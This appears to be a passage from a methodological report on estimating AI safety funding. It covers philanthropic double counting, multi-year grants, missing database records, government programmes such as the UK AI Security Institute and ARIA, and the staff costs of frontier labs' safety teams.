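McAleese used a stricter test and tried to count only research that was about AI safety and that no effective altruist funder had paid for. The second condition avoids double counting, because Open Philanthropy and similar funders already support many of the best-known university groups. His model gave a lower bound of $220,000 a year, which includes only academics connected to effective altruism, and an upper bound of $64 million, which includes everyone else. His best guess was about $1 million a year, or $11 million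 in 2023 with the NSF programme added.

The $1 million figure looks too low. OpenAI's Superalignment fellowships cost $150,000 per graduate student for one year, so $1 million would support fewer than seven students at that rate. More than 200 researchers list "AI safety" as an interest on Google Scholar. Many of them work outside universities or have grants from the funders in the table, but the rest probably cost more than $1 million.

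A better estimate of university funding would require someone to go through public research grants one by one and decide how much of each to count. Britain's £117 million programme for doctoral training in AI, for instance, covers health, agriculture and defence as well as trustworthy AI. Until someone does that work, it is sensible to leave universities out. Adding McAleese's upper bound would raise the 2024 total to about $175 million, and adding his best guess would raise it to about $112 million. The difference between the two is larger than any row except Open Philanthropy's.

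### Money the databases missed

Without the three guessed rows, McAleese's total for 2024 is $102.2 million. This is good evidence that funders had publicly disclosed about $100 million, nearly all of it as commitments. Actual philanthropic funding was almost certainly higher.

One reason is delay, as McAleese collected his data in January 2025, when some of Open Philanthropy's grants from late 2024 were probably not yet public. About two months before the end of the year, its database contained only $28 million in grants for technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* later gave its commitments to technical research for the whole year as roughly $50 million. If all of that is in McAleese's $63.6 million, only about $14 million remains for AI policy and fieldbuilding, which seems very little for a funder with separate teams for both. More likely, the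 database was incomplete, as it had been for 2021. Open Philanthropy gave away about $450 million across all causes that year, but at one point the database contained only about $350 million, mainly because staff had not finished publishing grants from the last few months. *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* also mentions backlogs and grantees who ask for a delay until they are ready to announce their grants themselves. The forecast of $80 million for Open Philanthropy may therefore have been closer to the truth than the comparison suggests, and Open Philanthropy's later total for 2024 is a better guide than a count made in January.

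Open Philanthropy also advises donors other than Good Ventures, but it generally leaves their grants out of the database to avoid taking credit for them. These donors provided about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Much of that was for a fund to reduce lead poisoning, so their share of AI safety funding could be quite different. Open Philanthropy called the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work.

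Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is probably the largest omission among the other funders. McAleese left it out because he thought it was small and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. But the 2026 digest *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. This suggests it moved between $20 million and $30 million in 2024, which would put it second in McAleese's table, ahead of SFF. Some of that money may already be in the table under the original donor's name. The rest came from people who don't publish a grant database.

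## Regranting, multi-year grants and other sources of error

McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024 counts some money twice, because two of the funders in his table had received money from a third. It also omits money not listed in any public database. The double counting makes the total too high and the omissions make it too low, so it helps to estimate the size of each.

### Removing money counted twice

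The correction for double counting is a subtraction:

Net total = all outlays by the counted funders − transfers among them

An outlay is any grant that a funder makes, including a grant to another funder. If a donor gives $1 million to a regranter, which passes it to a second regranter, which passes it to a research group, the outlays add up to $3 million. Two of the three payments were between funders, so the analyst subtracts $2 million.

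A transfer between funders is double-counted only if an estimate includes both of them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, makes some of its grants through Manifund, an online funding platform. McAleese's table has a row for Manifund but none for AISTOF, so subtracting this money would leave it out of the total.

Two transfers in the 2024 table are fairly clear. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to NSF for its safety programme. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the programme had $20 million for two years, so Open Philanthropy's share was $2.5 million a year. According to EA Funds' *Institutional Funding*, Open Philanthropy was also the largest institutional donor to EA Funds, which ran LTFF.

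| Step | Millions of dollars | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's total for 2024 | 111.2 | |
| Open Philanthropy's share of the NSF programme | −2.5 | The $5 million was spread evenly over two years |
| Open Philanthropy's share of LTFF's grants | −1.6 | It supplied 40 percent of the $4 million, as it did of LTFF's budget in 2022 |
| Net total | 107.1 | There were no other transfers |

The correction is 3.7 percent. The 40 percent assumption is less certain, because Open Philanthropy changed how it supported LTFF in 2023. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, it gave $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Donors had used up the match by 21 December 2023. If LTFF had spent all of the $3.5 million by then and received nothing more from Open Philanthropy, the overlap in 2024 was zero. If it still had the full amount, Open Philanthropy's money could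 have covered about 65 percent of the $5.4 million that LTFF gave to all causes in 2024. That share of the $4 million for AI safety is $2.6 million. The net total would then be between $106.1 million and $108.7 million.

The two counts of the same dollar may also fall in different years. NSF's call for proposals named Open Philanthropy as a partner in February 2023, so Open Philanthropy had probably committed its $5 million by then. Since McAleese dates grants by award, the $5 million would be in his figures for 2023 or earlier, and half of it would appear again in NSF's row for 2024. Any LTFF money that arrived in 2023 and went out in 2024 would also be counted once in each year. The 2024 total may therefore contain no double counting, even though a sum of several years does. The $107.1 million is the right figure for a series that counts every dollar once, under its original donor.

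Other transfers probably exist. For example, SFF has supported LTFF in the past, and OpenAI helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. But these transfers cannot change the total much. Even if all the money in the rows for NSF, LTFF, the AI Safety Fund and Manifund had come from other funders in the table, the correction would be $18.5 million and the net total $92.7 million. That correction is far too high, since Congress supplied most of NSF's money.

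### Whom to credit

There are now many more funds than in 2024, and more of them share donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that some money may appear in more than one row of its summary table, though it expects little effect on the overall picture. Four arrangements cause most of the overlaps.

| Arrangement | Whom to credit | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A regranter spends a larger donor's money | The original donor | The regranter's grants, up to the amount the donor supplied |
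| An adviser directs a client's money | The client | The adviser's total, except for clients who publish nothing |
| Several donors pool their money | Each donor, for its own share | The fund's total, except for anonymous donors |
| A government programme has private co-funders | Each contributor, for its own share | The partners' money, from the government's figure |

Regranted money can be hard to trace, as it is with BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. BlueDot has since started regranting, and gave away about $9.1 million in 2026 up to 1 November. Outsiders can't tell how much of that came from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so a proportional split would attribute 36 percent of its grants, or $3.3 million, to Coefficient Giving. The true figure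 may well be higher, because in September 2026 Coefficient Giving also transferred one of its own grant programmes to BlueDot, with money to run it.

Money that passes through several funds can also be counted more than once. LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's managers decided to distribute up to three quarters of the balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders give money in joint rounds. The rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. A dollar that Open Philanthropy once gave to LTFF could appear in the totals for Open Philanthropy, LTFF and Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons also lets selected people make immediate grants and reimburses them from the project's allocation in the next round. An analyst who adds the immediate grant to the allocation counts the same support twice.

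Donor advisers create a different problem because they report money they never owned. Longview Philanthropy says it "directed" more than $75 million to all causes in 2025. Most of this was its clients' money, given on Longview's recommendation, and the rest came from funds Longview runs. If a client also publishes its grants, the same gift is reported twice. Coefficient Giving is expanding its advisory practice, so two advisers could also claim the same gift. The simplest rule is to count the client's list where there is one and use the adviser's figure only for the remainder.

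SFF is also close to being an adviser, so a count should never include the full totals for both SFF and Jaan Tallinn. In its main round of 2026, SFF recommended $63.1 million in grants, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. Adding the 2026 totals for SFF and Coefficient Giving gives a figure that is $29.0 million too high if Coefficient Giving's total includes Moskovitz's gifts through SFF, but nothing needs to be subtracted if he gave that money separately.

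The rule is often hard to apply to pooled funds. When several funders on Lightcone Commons want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so a funder with $10 million in the round would pay twice as much towards a project as one with $5 million. But the platform's list of funders for its first round no longer includes two anonymous donors, who had offered at least $5 million between them, and it gives amounts for only two funders. When nobody publishes the shares, the only safe option is to count the fund's grants once and subtract any contributions the other funders have disclosed.

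The Alignment Project in Britain presents all these difficulties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Crediting the whole sum to the British government would overstate its contribution by at least a fifth. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and public bodies in Canada and Australia, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Most have not published how much they gave. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, as well as venture capital from private investors. The credits should be listed separately, because their list price may be well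 above what they cost Amazon, and the venture capital should be excluded from a total for grants.

Joint calls for proposals can also be counted more than once. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and three other funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents. An analyst who added up the headline figure from each funder's announcement would count $50 million instead of $10 million.

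The OECD's rule for aid that passes through bodies like the World Bank would work well for regranters. To estimate how much the field received, an analyst would count regranters' grants and leave out contributions to regranters. To find out who paid, the analyst would do the reverse. The first method is usually more practical because most regranters publish at least some of their grants, while their donors often publish nothing. It also matches the formula, which removes transfers and keeps the final grants.

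### Two grants from 2026

Multi-year grants leave the long-run total unchanged, but they can distort a single year far more than double counting does.

Coefficient Giving committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Counting these grants when they are committed adds at least $138 million to 2026 and nothing to later years. The table compares this with counting the money when it is spent, in millions of dollars. It assumes that both grants start on 1 October 2026, that Redwood's is exactly $70 million and that each organisation spends its grant at a steady rate.

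| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 138.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 138.0 |
| Spending by Epoch AI | 5.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 68.0 |
| Spending by Redwood Research | 8.8 | 35.0 | 26.3 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Spending by both | 14.4 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 17.0 | 138.0 |

Counting the two grants when they are committed adds nearly ten times as much to the 2026 total as counting them when they are spent. Even a full year of spending from both grants comes to only $57.7 million. Actual spending will probably start more slowly than the table assumes, because Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity and has to hire the staff first.

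The earlier example of three-year grants that double each year is one case of a general formula. If a funder's commitments grow by a factor of g each year, and it pays each grant in n equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of the award, payments as a share of that year's commitments are

(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gⁿ⁻¹) / n

If commitments triple every year, the share is 67 percent for two-year grants and 48 percent for three-year grants.

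Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If all of these were three-year grants paid in equal annual parts, it would pay out about $506 million in 2026, a third of the three years' total. With two-year grants, the figure would be about $676 million. Many of its grants are shorter and some recipients may get most of their money early, so actual payments could be higher. If commitments then stayed at $1 billion a year, payments on the three-year schedule would still rise, to $784 million in 2027 and $1 billion in 2028.

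The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, shows the gap between commitments and payments. By late September 2026 it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes, most of them outside AI safety, and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures quoted in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its goal of giving $1 billion within a year refers to approved agreements, so adding a total based on that goal to another funder's payments would mix commitments with money paid out.

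Some pledges do not have a fixed length. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, which works out to between €7 million and €17 million a year.

Government awards have the same problem. NSF offered three-year grants of up to $800,000 and four-year grants of up to $1.5 million, and expected to make at most five of the smaller grants and four of the larger ones each year. If it made all nine at the maximum size, a year's awards would total $10 million, the amount in McAleese's table, but would pay for only about $2.8 million of research a year.

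### What the databases leave out

The largest gaps tend to be recent grants that a funder has announced but not yet added to its database. In autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's database listed 75 grants for that year under its main AI fund, worth $240.6 million. It did not include the grant to Redwood Research, $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, or $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. These three total at least $240 million, so the database was missing about half the money.

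Older records can also be incomplete. LTFF's public database contains 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while a chart from EA Funds shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so the database is missing about 14 percent of the money. The two sources agree exactly for 2025, so the missing grants are from other years. EA Funds also adds some grants months late. In the second half of October 2026, it added seven LTFF grants from the first quarter, which more than doubled the amount recorded for the year.

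The estimate for SFF depends on which rounds and grants are included. SFF's website lists a 2024 total of $41 million, about twice the main round that McAleese used. Applying his share of two thirds to the $41 million gives about $27 million for AI safety, $14 million more than the figure in his table. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned about $29 million of the fund's $34.3 million to AI in 2025. Applying that higher share to 2024 gives about $35 million. With either share, the amount missing from McAleese's SFF figure is several times the $4.1 million that the double-counting correction removed.

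Other grants are public but appear under another heading. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists a two-year grant of $4.1 million under global catastrophic risks, though the grant's description places it in Open Philanthropy's focus area for advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's fund for global catastrophic risks has $85.0 million in grants for 2025, some of it for AI safety. Leaving the fund out therefore underestimates AI safety funding, while including all of it may overestimate it. The fund's total for 2025 was $97.0 million two weeks before one of the *Bulletin*'s checks, and staff presumably changed the date or category of some grants after that.

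Investments in companies are even easier to misclassify. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in AI policy. It expects these investments, which also include biosecurity companies, to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. An analyst who looks only at grants could count the gift of shares to a malaria charity but miss the cash invested in the company.

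Individual donors are the hardest to find. Someone who gives $500,000 directly to a research group may publish nothing, and the group need not say who gave it. Funds with private donors pose the same problem on a larger scale. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety funding, fills such gaps with best guesses. It estimates a total of $47 million for AISTOF but has individual records for only 9 percent of that. *Announcing Trace* put the database's total at $2.8 billion in August 2026. By 1 November it had reached $3.5 billion, though some of the increase came from new grants. Trace also relies mostly on AI to assign grants to causes, so some grants will be misclassified.

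Leaving out funders can reverse the apparent trend. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which covers effective altruist funding for all causes, first found a steady decline after 2022. According to a comment on it, funding had increased once the missing funders were included, mainly because of Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund.

Totals can also be too high, because some announced money never arrives. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but the *Bulletin* found no sign that this had happened. SFF lowered the total for its 2026 main round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it. It also withdrew its recommendation for one researcher after objecting to his public statements, although he had received an earlier grant.

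### Checking the total with tax returns

Analysts can use US charity tax returns to find some of the missing money. They list the organisations that do the work, take each one's spending from its Form 990, estimate the share that goes to AI safety, and add up the results. They must subtract grants from one listed organisation to another, just as they would when counting from funders' records. They then compare the total with what the known funders paid.

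Suppose the known funders paid these organisations $100 million in a year, while the returns show $110 million in spending and a $10 million rise in reserves. The organisations must have received $120 million, so $20 million came from donors not on the list, or from other income such as fees and investments. If the returns instead show $80 million in spending and a $20 million rise in reserves, the list of funders is probably complete. Without the figure for reserves, the analyst might wrongly conclude that $20 million was missing.

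The total should be based on spending rather than revenue, because a nonprofit may record an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised, which brings back the timing problem. Redwood Research, for example, could report a large part of its two-year grant as income on its tax return long before spending the money.

For organisations that have not yet filed, Good Ventures' typical share of funding provides a rougher check. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, organisations eligible for Good Ventures money often get about 80 percent of their funding from it. If that holds for Epoch AI, its $22.7 million a year implies a total budget of about $28 million. This is only a starting point, because the share varies between organisations and a large new grant may raise it.

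Tax returns are most useful for checking the funding of independent American nonprofits that work only on AI safety. The Alignment Project's grantees include researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford, whose projects are not listed separately in their universities' accounts. Organisations in Britain or Germany file in their own countries under different rules, and companies do not file Form 990, the American nonprofit return. Small projects often operate inside a larger charity and have no return of their own. BlueDot's 1,181 smallest grants average about $3,000, so tracing them through the recipients' taxes is impractical. Returns also arrive too late to check the current year.

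Where tax returns exist, they can be used to check for missing grants, but they can also introduce duplicates. Trace takes data from both the Future of Life Institute's website and its Form 990, so the same grant may appear twice with different dates or slightly different names. Matching these entries is tedious, but without it some grants could be counted twice.

### Which error is larger

For 2024, missing money is a larger error than double counting. The identified overlaps total about $4 million, and even the unrealistically high upper bound is $18.5 million. SFF's row alone may be $14 million too low, and Longview's clients probably gave millions more that the table omits. The biggest gap is for Open Philanthropy. McAleese counted $63.6 million from it, but it later reported $168 million. A broader definition may explain some of that $104 million difference, but it would have to explain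 nearly all of it for double counting to be the larger error.

Adding up funders' totals for 2026 could count some money twice. The overlaps with known amounts are $29.0 million from Moskovitz through SFF, about $5 million that he offered for the first Lightcone Commons round, $2 million from LTFF for the same round, $9.1 million in grants from BlueDot and $2.8 million from AISTOF through Manifund. They add up to about $48 million, assuming that Coefficient Giving's total includes all of Moskovitz's gifts and that its money paid for every BlueDot grant. A count based on public databases would instead miss five times that amount from just three of Coefficient Giving's grants.

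A count based on funders' own announcements would include those three grants, so double counting would matter relatively more. The main uncertainty would then be Longview, which aimed to move $200 million in 2026. If a quarter of that also appeared in its clients' own figures, total double counting would be twice the known amount. Timing would still matter far more, because on the three-year schedule Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 exceed its payments by almost $500 million, about ten times the known amount of double counting.

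## Government money since 2023

McAleese's table for 2024 has only one government row, the $10 million from NSF. Britain was spending about £50 million on its AI institute that year ($62.5 million at $1.25 to the pound), almost as much as McAleese counted for Open Philanthropy. Several other governments have since set up smaller programmes. Some of the announcements give a lump sum but not the number of years it covers.

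### Britain

The British government announced a taskforce on large AI models in April 2023, with an initial £100 million and no stated term. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt such models, so it was unclear how much of the money was for safety. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute lists its main activities as testing leading AI systems before release, advising British and allied officials, and doing research.

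The initial £100 million would last two years at £50 million a year, but the reader who forecast $189 million for 2024 had assumed it would last about six.

DSIT (2025), the British ministry for science and technology, gives the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. Those four years add up to the £240 million that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, pledged to the institute in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The pledge reduced the institute's yearly budget by 9 percent before inflation. DSIT describes the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations".

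In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, again without saying what period it covers (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute receives the money in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it receives everything in one year, its budget will rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) mentions £120 million for the institute but not that it is additional, so readers could easily mistake it for the institute's whole budget.

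DSIT calls its budget figures a guide and says it may move money between years or away from programmes that underspend. The institute's actual spending would be the best figure for an annual total, but the budget is a reasonable substitute until accounts are available.

Some of the institute's budget goes to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. Adding this programme to the institute's budget would probably count the £5 million twice.

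The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, runs the other large British programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. DSIT's table shows only ARIA's total budget, which rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. If Safeguarded AI lasts four years and spends evenly, it costs £14.75 million a year, or 8 percent of ARIA's 2025/26 budget. Most of the "at least £1bn" that Reeves pledged to ARIA in the spending review is therefore for other subjects.

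### Other governments

The American institute is far smaller than the British one. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and received $10 million in 2024. The Biden administration asked Congress for roughly $50 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular budget for that year and mostly extended the previous year's funding. A total based on the request would have been about five times too high. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It works on technical standards as well as testing, and the $10 million covers both.

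The table gives yearly amounts for the main programmes. The exchange rates and the amounts for ARIA's programme and the bodies outside Britain come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset published in July 2026.

| Programme | Announced sum | Term | Per year | US dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | 1 year | £66 million | $82.5 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | 4 years | £60 million | $75.0 million |
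| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 4 years (assumed) | £14.75 million | $18.4 million |
| US institute, now CAISI | $10 million | 1 year | $10 million | $10.0 million |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | 2 years | $10 million | $10.0 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | 5 years | C$10 million | $7.3 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | 4 years | A$7.5 million | $4.9 million |
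| EU AI Office, safety evaluations | €9.08 million | 3 years (assumed) | €3.0 million | $3.3 million |

The pound has since risen. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the additional £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the dollar amounts in the British rows would be 7 percent larger.

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India also have AI safety institutes, but the dataset has no funding figure for any Asian government. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety and evaluation, which probably cost the most. The missing Asian budgets could therefore be quite small,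 even where an institute exists, though nobody has shown that they are.

### Governments and philanthropy compared

One of the main findings of *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The paper covers 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, including about $764 million of what it calls itemised grants. It attributes $159 million of this to the UK institute and $74 million to ARIA.

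Its own figures don't show governments overtaking philanthropists over the period as a whole. The funders' totals are $415 million from philanthropy, $339 million from governments and $9 million from the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. Governments did overtake Open Philanthropy, which has $177 million in the itemised record. The claim that they overtook all philanthropists could only be true of yearly amounts, which depend heavily on how the dataset records government and philanthropic funding.

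Most of the government entries are whole programme budgets, entered at the full announced amount. The $159 million for the UK institute matches the taskforce's £100 million plus the £27 million Alignment Project, which is only partly public money. The figure leaves out the institute's regular 2025/26 budget, so it is probably too low as a total for the institute, but it assigns far too much money to 2023.

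The entries for Open Philanthropy are individual grants, and many are missing. The author also gives a second figure of $304.5 million for this funder, based on its yearly totals up to 2024. Even that includes only about $28 million for 2024, and the author found no total for its AI safety giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's own figures, which also cover security and fieldbuilding, are $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025.

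Whether governments provided more than Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF in 2023 depends on when the British money is counted. If the taskforce's £100 million and NSF's $20 million are both counted in full that year, governments provided $145 million, compared with roughly $80 million from the other three funders. But the taskforce only began in April. At £50 million a year, it would have spent about £34 million ($43 million) by the end of December. Adding $10 million for NSF's first year brings the government total to $53 million. Some of the $80 million was also for later years, so the actual gap was smaller than these figures suggest.

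The fairest comparison for 2024 and 2025 puts both sides on a yearly basis, as the next table does in millions of dollars. The UK institute's figures are based on an assumed £50 million for the financial year 2024/25, and on the 2025/26 budget divided between calendar years. Coefficient Giving's figures are again based on the assumption that grants last three years and are paid in equal yearly amounts. They include McAleese's $46 million for 2023 but leave out earlier grants.

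| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| US institute | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Canadian, Australian and EU programmes | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Governments | 106.4 | 121.4 |
| Coefficient Giving, estimated payments | 71.3 | 188.3 |
| SFF, estimated AI safety grants | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Two philanthropic funders | 98.3 | 217.3 |

Philanthropy probably provided slightly more than governments in 2024, although the table shows the opposite. The government total includes Canada's institute, which opened only in November 2024, and Australia's, which was announced a year later. Without the Canadian, Australian and EU programmes, that total is $91 million. The philanthropic total is too low because it covers only two funders and omits the last instalments of grants from 2022. Philanthropy was clearly ahead in 2025, when two funders alone provided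 almost 1.8 times as much as governments. The gap was even wider if many of Coefficient Giving's grants last less than three years.

Counting announcements instead of yearly amounts can reverse the result for 2025. The UK institute's £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million for the next four years total £306 million ($383 million), slightly more than the $380 million that Coefficient Giving and SFF committed to AI safety in 2025. The yearly comparison is more reliable because a government can cut a budget for 2029 at any time before then, and DSIT has said that it may move money around, whereas a signed grant agreement usually obliges the funder to pay.

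The gap between philanthropic and government spending widened in 2026, with philanthropy giving more. Under DSIT's plans, the UK institute's budget for the calendar year is £61.5 million, about the same as in 2025, and the institute is unlikely to spend much of the additional £120 million before 2027. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Even if it pays out only half of that during the year, governments would have to spend about four times as much as in 2025 to match it.

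As the dataset shows, governments went from providing almost nothing to providing a large share of the money within a few years, but they probably haven't overtaken philanthropy in any single year. Although the dataset shows funding from half a dozen governments, Britain provides 79 percent of the government money for 2025 in the table above. A British decision to close or redirect the institute would change the total far more than anything Canada or Australia is likely to do.

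### Security, regulation and defence

The comparison defines government safety spending narrowly, as money for testing advanced AI systems and for research on keeping them under control. Even so, it includes some work that a stricter definition would exclude. For example, the UK institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, which is as much a national security issue as an AI safety one. DSIT publishes a single figure for the whole institute, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to each.

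A wider definition also counts research on making AI reliable and secure. This includes NSF's programme, at $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and a $10 million programme in 2024 at DARPA, the US military's research agency, on defending AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. Together they raise the government total for 2024 from $106 million to about $126 million, too close to the two philanthropic funders' total to say which was larger. In Britain, Sims reports an initial £8.22 million for a Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the AI institute. Sims doesn't say what period the money covers. If the laboratory spent it all in 2025, the government total for that year would rise from $121 million to about $132 million, still well below the two philanthropic funders.

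The AI safety total in the British budget of October 2026 is much larger if it includes cyber defence and biosecurity. Koopman puts the whole package for "AI safety and British tech firms" at more than £700 million. The table sorts the package's main security measures, in millions of pounds, and includes an investment fund for comparison.

| Measure | Amount | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
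| AI Security Institute | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 0 | 165 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cyber security for public services | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 539 | 160 | 479 |

The National Agentic Security Unit belongs in the narrow count because its job is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield mostly use AI to protect other things, such as power networks and companies. The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Both would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make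 a weapon. The Sovereign AI Fund invests in British AI companies, so it belongs in neither count.

There is a reasonable case for the wide count. Bengio and colleagues include cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks of advanced AI, and they treat society's resilience as one way to manage those risks. A laboratory that detects outbreaks early would therefore count, because it reduces the harm AI could do. Bengio and colleagues also cover effects on the labour market, so the £10 million a year that HM Treasury announced for studying how AI will change jobs would count as well. But it is hard to say where the wide count should stop, since better passwords in hospitals also limit what an AI-assisted attacker can do, and few people would call them AI safety.

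The narrow count is more useful for a comparison with philanthropy because the philanthropic totals mostly leave out general biosecurity and cyber defence. Coefficient Giving, for instance, has a separate biosecurity programme, and including the British laboratory in the government total while leaving that programme out of the philanthropic one would skew the comparison. The laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits should not appear in a government total because they are a gift from companies.

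Regulation is harder to exclude consistently. The EU AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, but the table of programmes includes only €9.08 million for evaluations, not the salaries of the officials who apply the rules. Philanthropic totals include grants to policy institutes that argue for such rules, and if that work counts as AI safety, enforcing the rules should count too. A wide count would include the officials' salaries, but the dataset has no separate figure for them. Leaving them out understates government spending, probably by more in the EU than in Britain, where the institute advises and tests but does not regulate.

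Military AI spending is so large that including it would make the total meaningless. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 for descriptions that mentioned AI. They found 1,743 contracts, under which the government had legally committed $7.2 billion. The contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used them in full, with the Defense Department accounting for 98.9 percent of that amount.

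The search picks up any contract with the term in its description, whether it pays for safety tests or for software that sorts satellite images. Denford and colleagues group the contracts by agency, industry and contract type, none of which identifies safety work. The $7.2 billion averages about $2.8 billion a year over the 31 months, more than 20 times the narrow government total for 2025. Some of it may well pay for relevant research. If 1 percent did, that would be $28 million a year, slightly more than the combined yearly budgets of the American, Canadian, Australian and EU programmes in the narrow count.

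## What frontier labs spend on safety

Unlike governments, frontier labs seldom publish budgets for AI safety, although they employ many of the field's researchers and control far more computing power than any nonprofit. Analysts have instead counted safety staff and looked for clues in public promises and lists of publications. In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct figure, an estimate of how much of its computing power went to safety during one week in July.

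### Counting staff

McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year for safety work inside companies covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a start-up that launched in 2022. His model gave a range of $19 million to $54 million. The formula is simple:

Yearly cost = number of safety staff × average gross salary × 2

The doubling covers an employer's costs besides salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30 percent to salaries, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese chose a factor of two after looking at the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. Computing probably explains part of the difference, because Redwood runs experiments on AI models, while MIRI's research was mostly mathematical.

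The estimate depends heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of two, an estimate of $32 million implies a payroll of $16 million, which would pay for 80 people at an average of $200,000. The same payroll gives about $26 million with MIRI's multiplier and $53 million with Redwood's. These two figures span almost all of McAleese's range, before allowing for any uncertainty about staff numbers or salaries.

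McAleese estimated what these teams would cost if they were nonprofits. The companies almost certainly spent more, mainly because of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which is why he called his estimate conservative. A nonprofit researcher can use only the chips a grant will pay for, while a researcher at a frontier lab may be able to use thousands.

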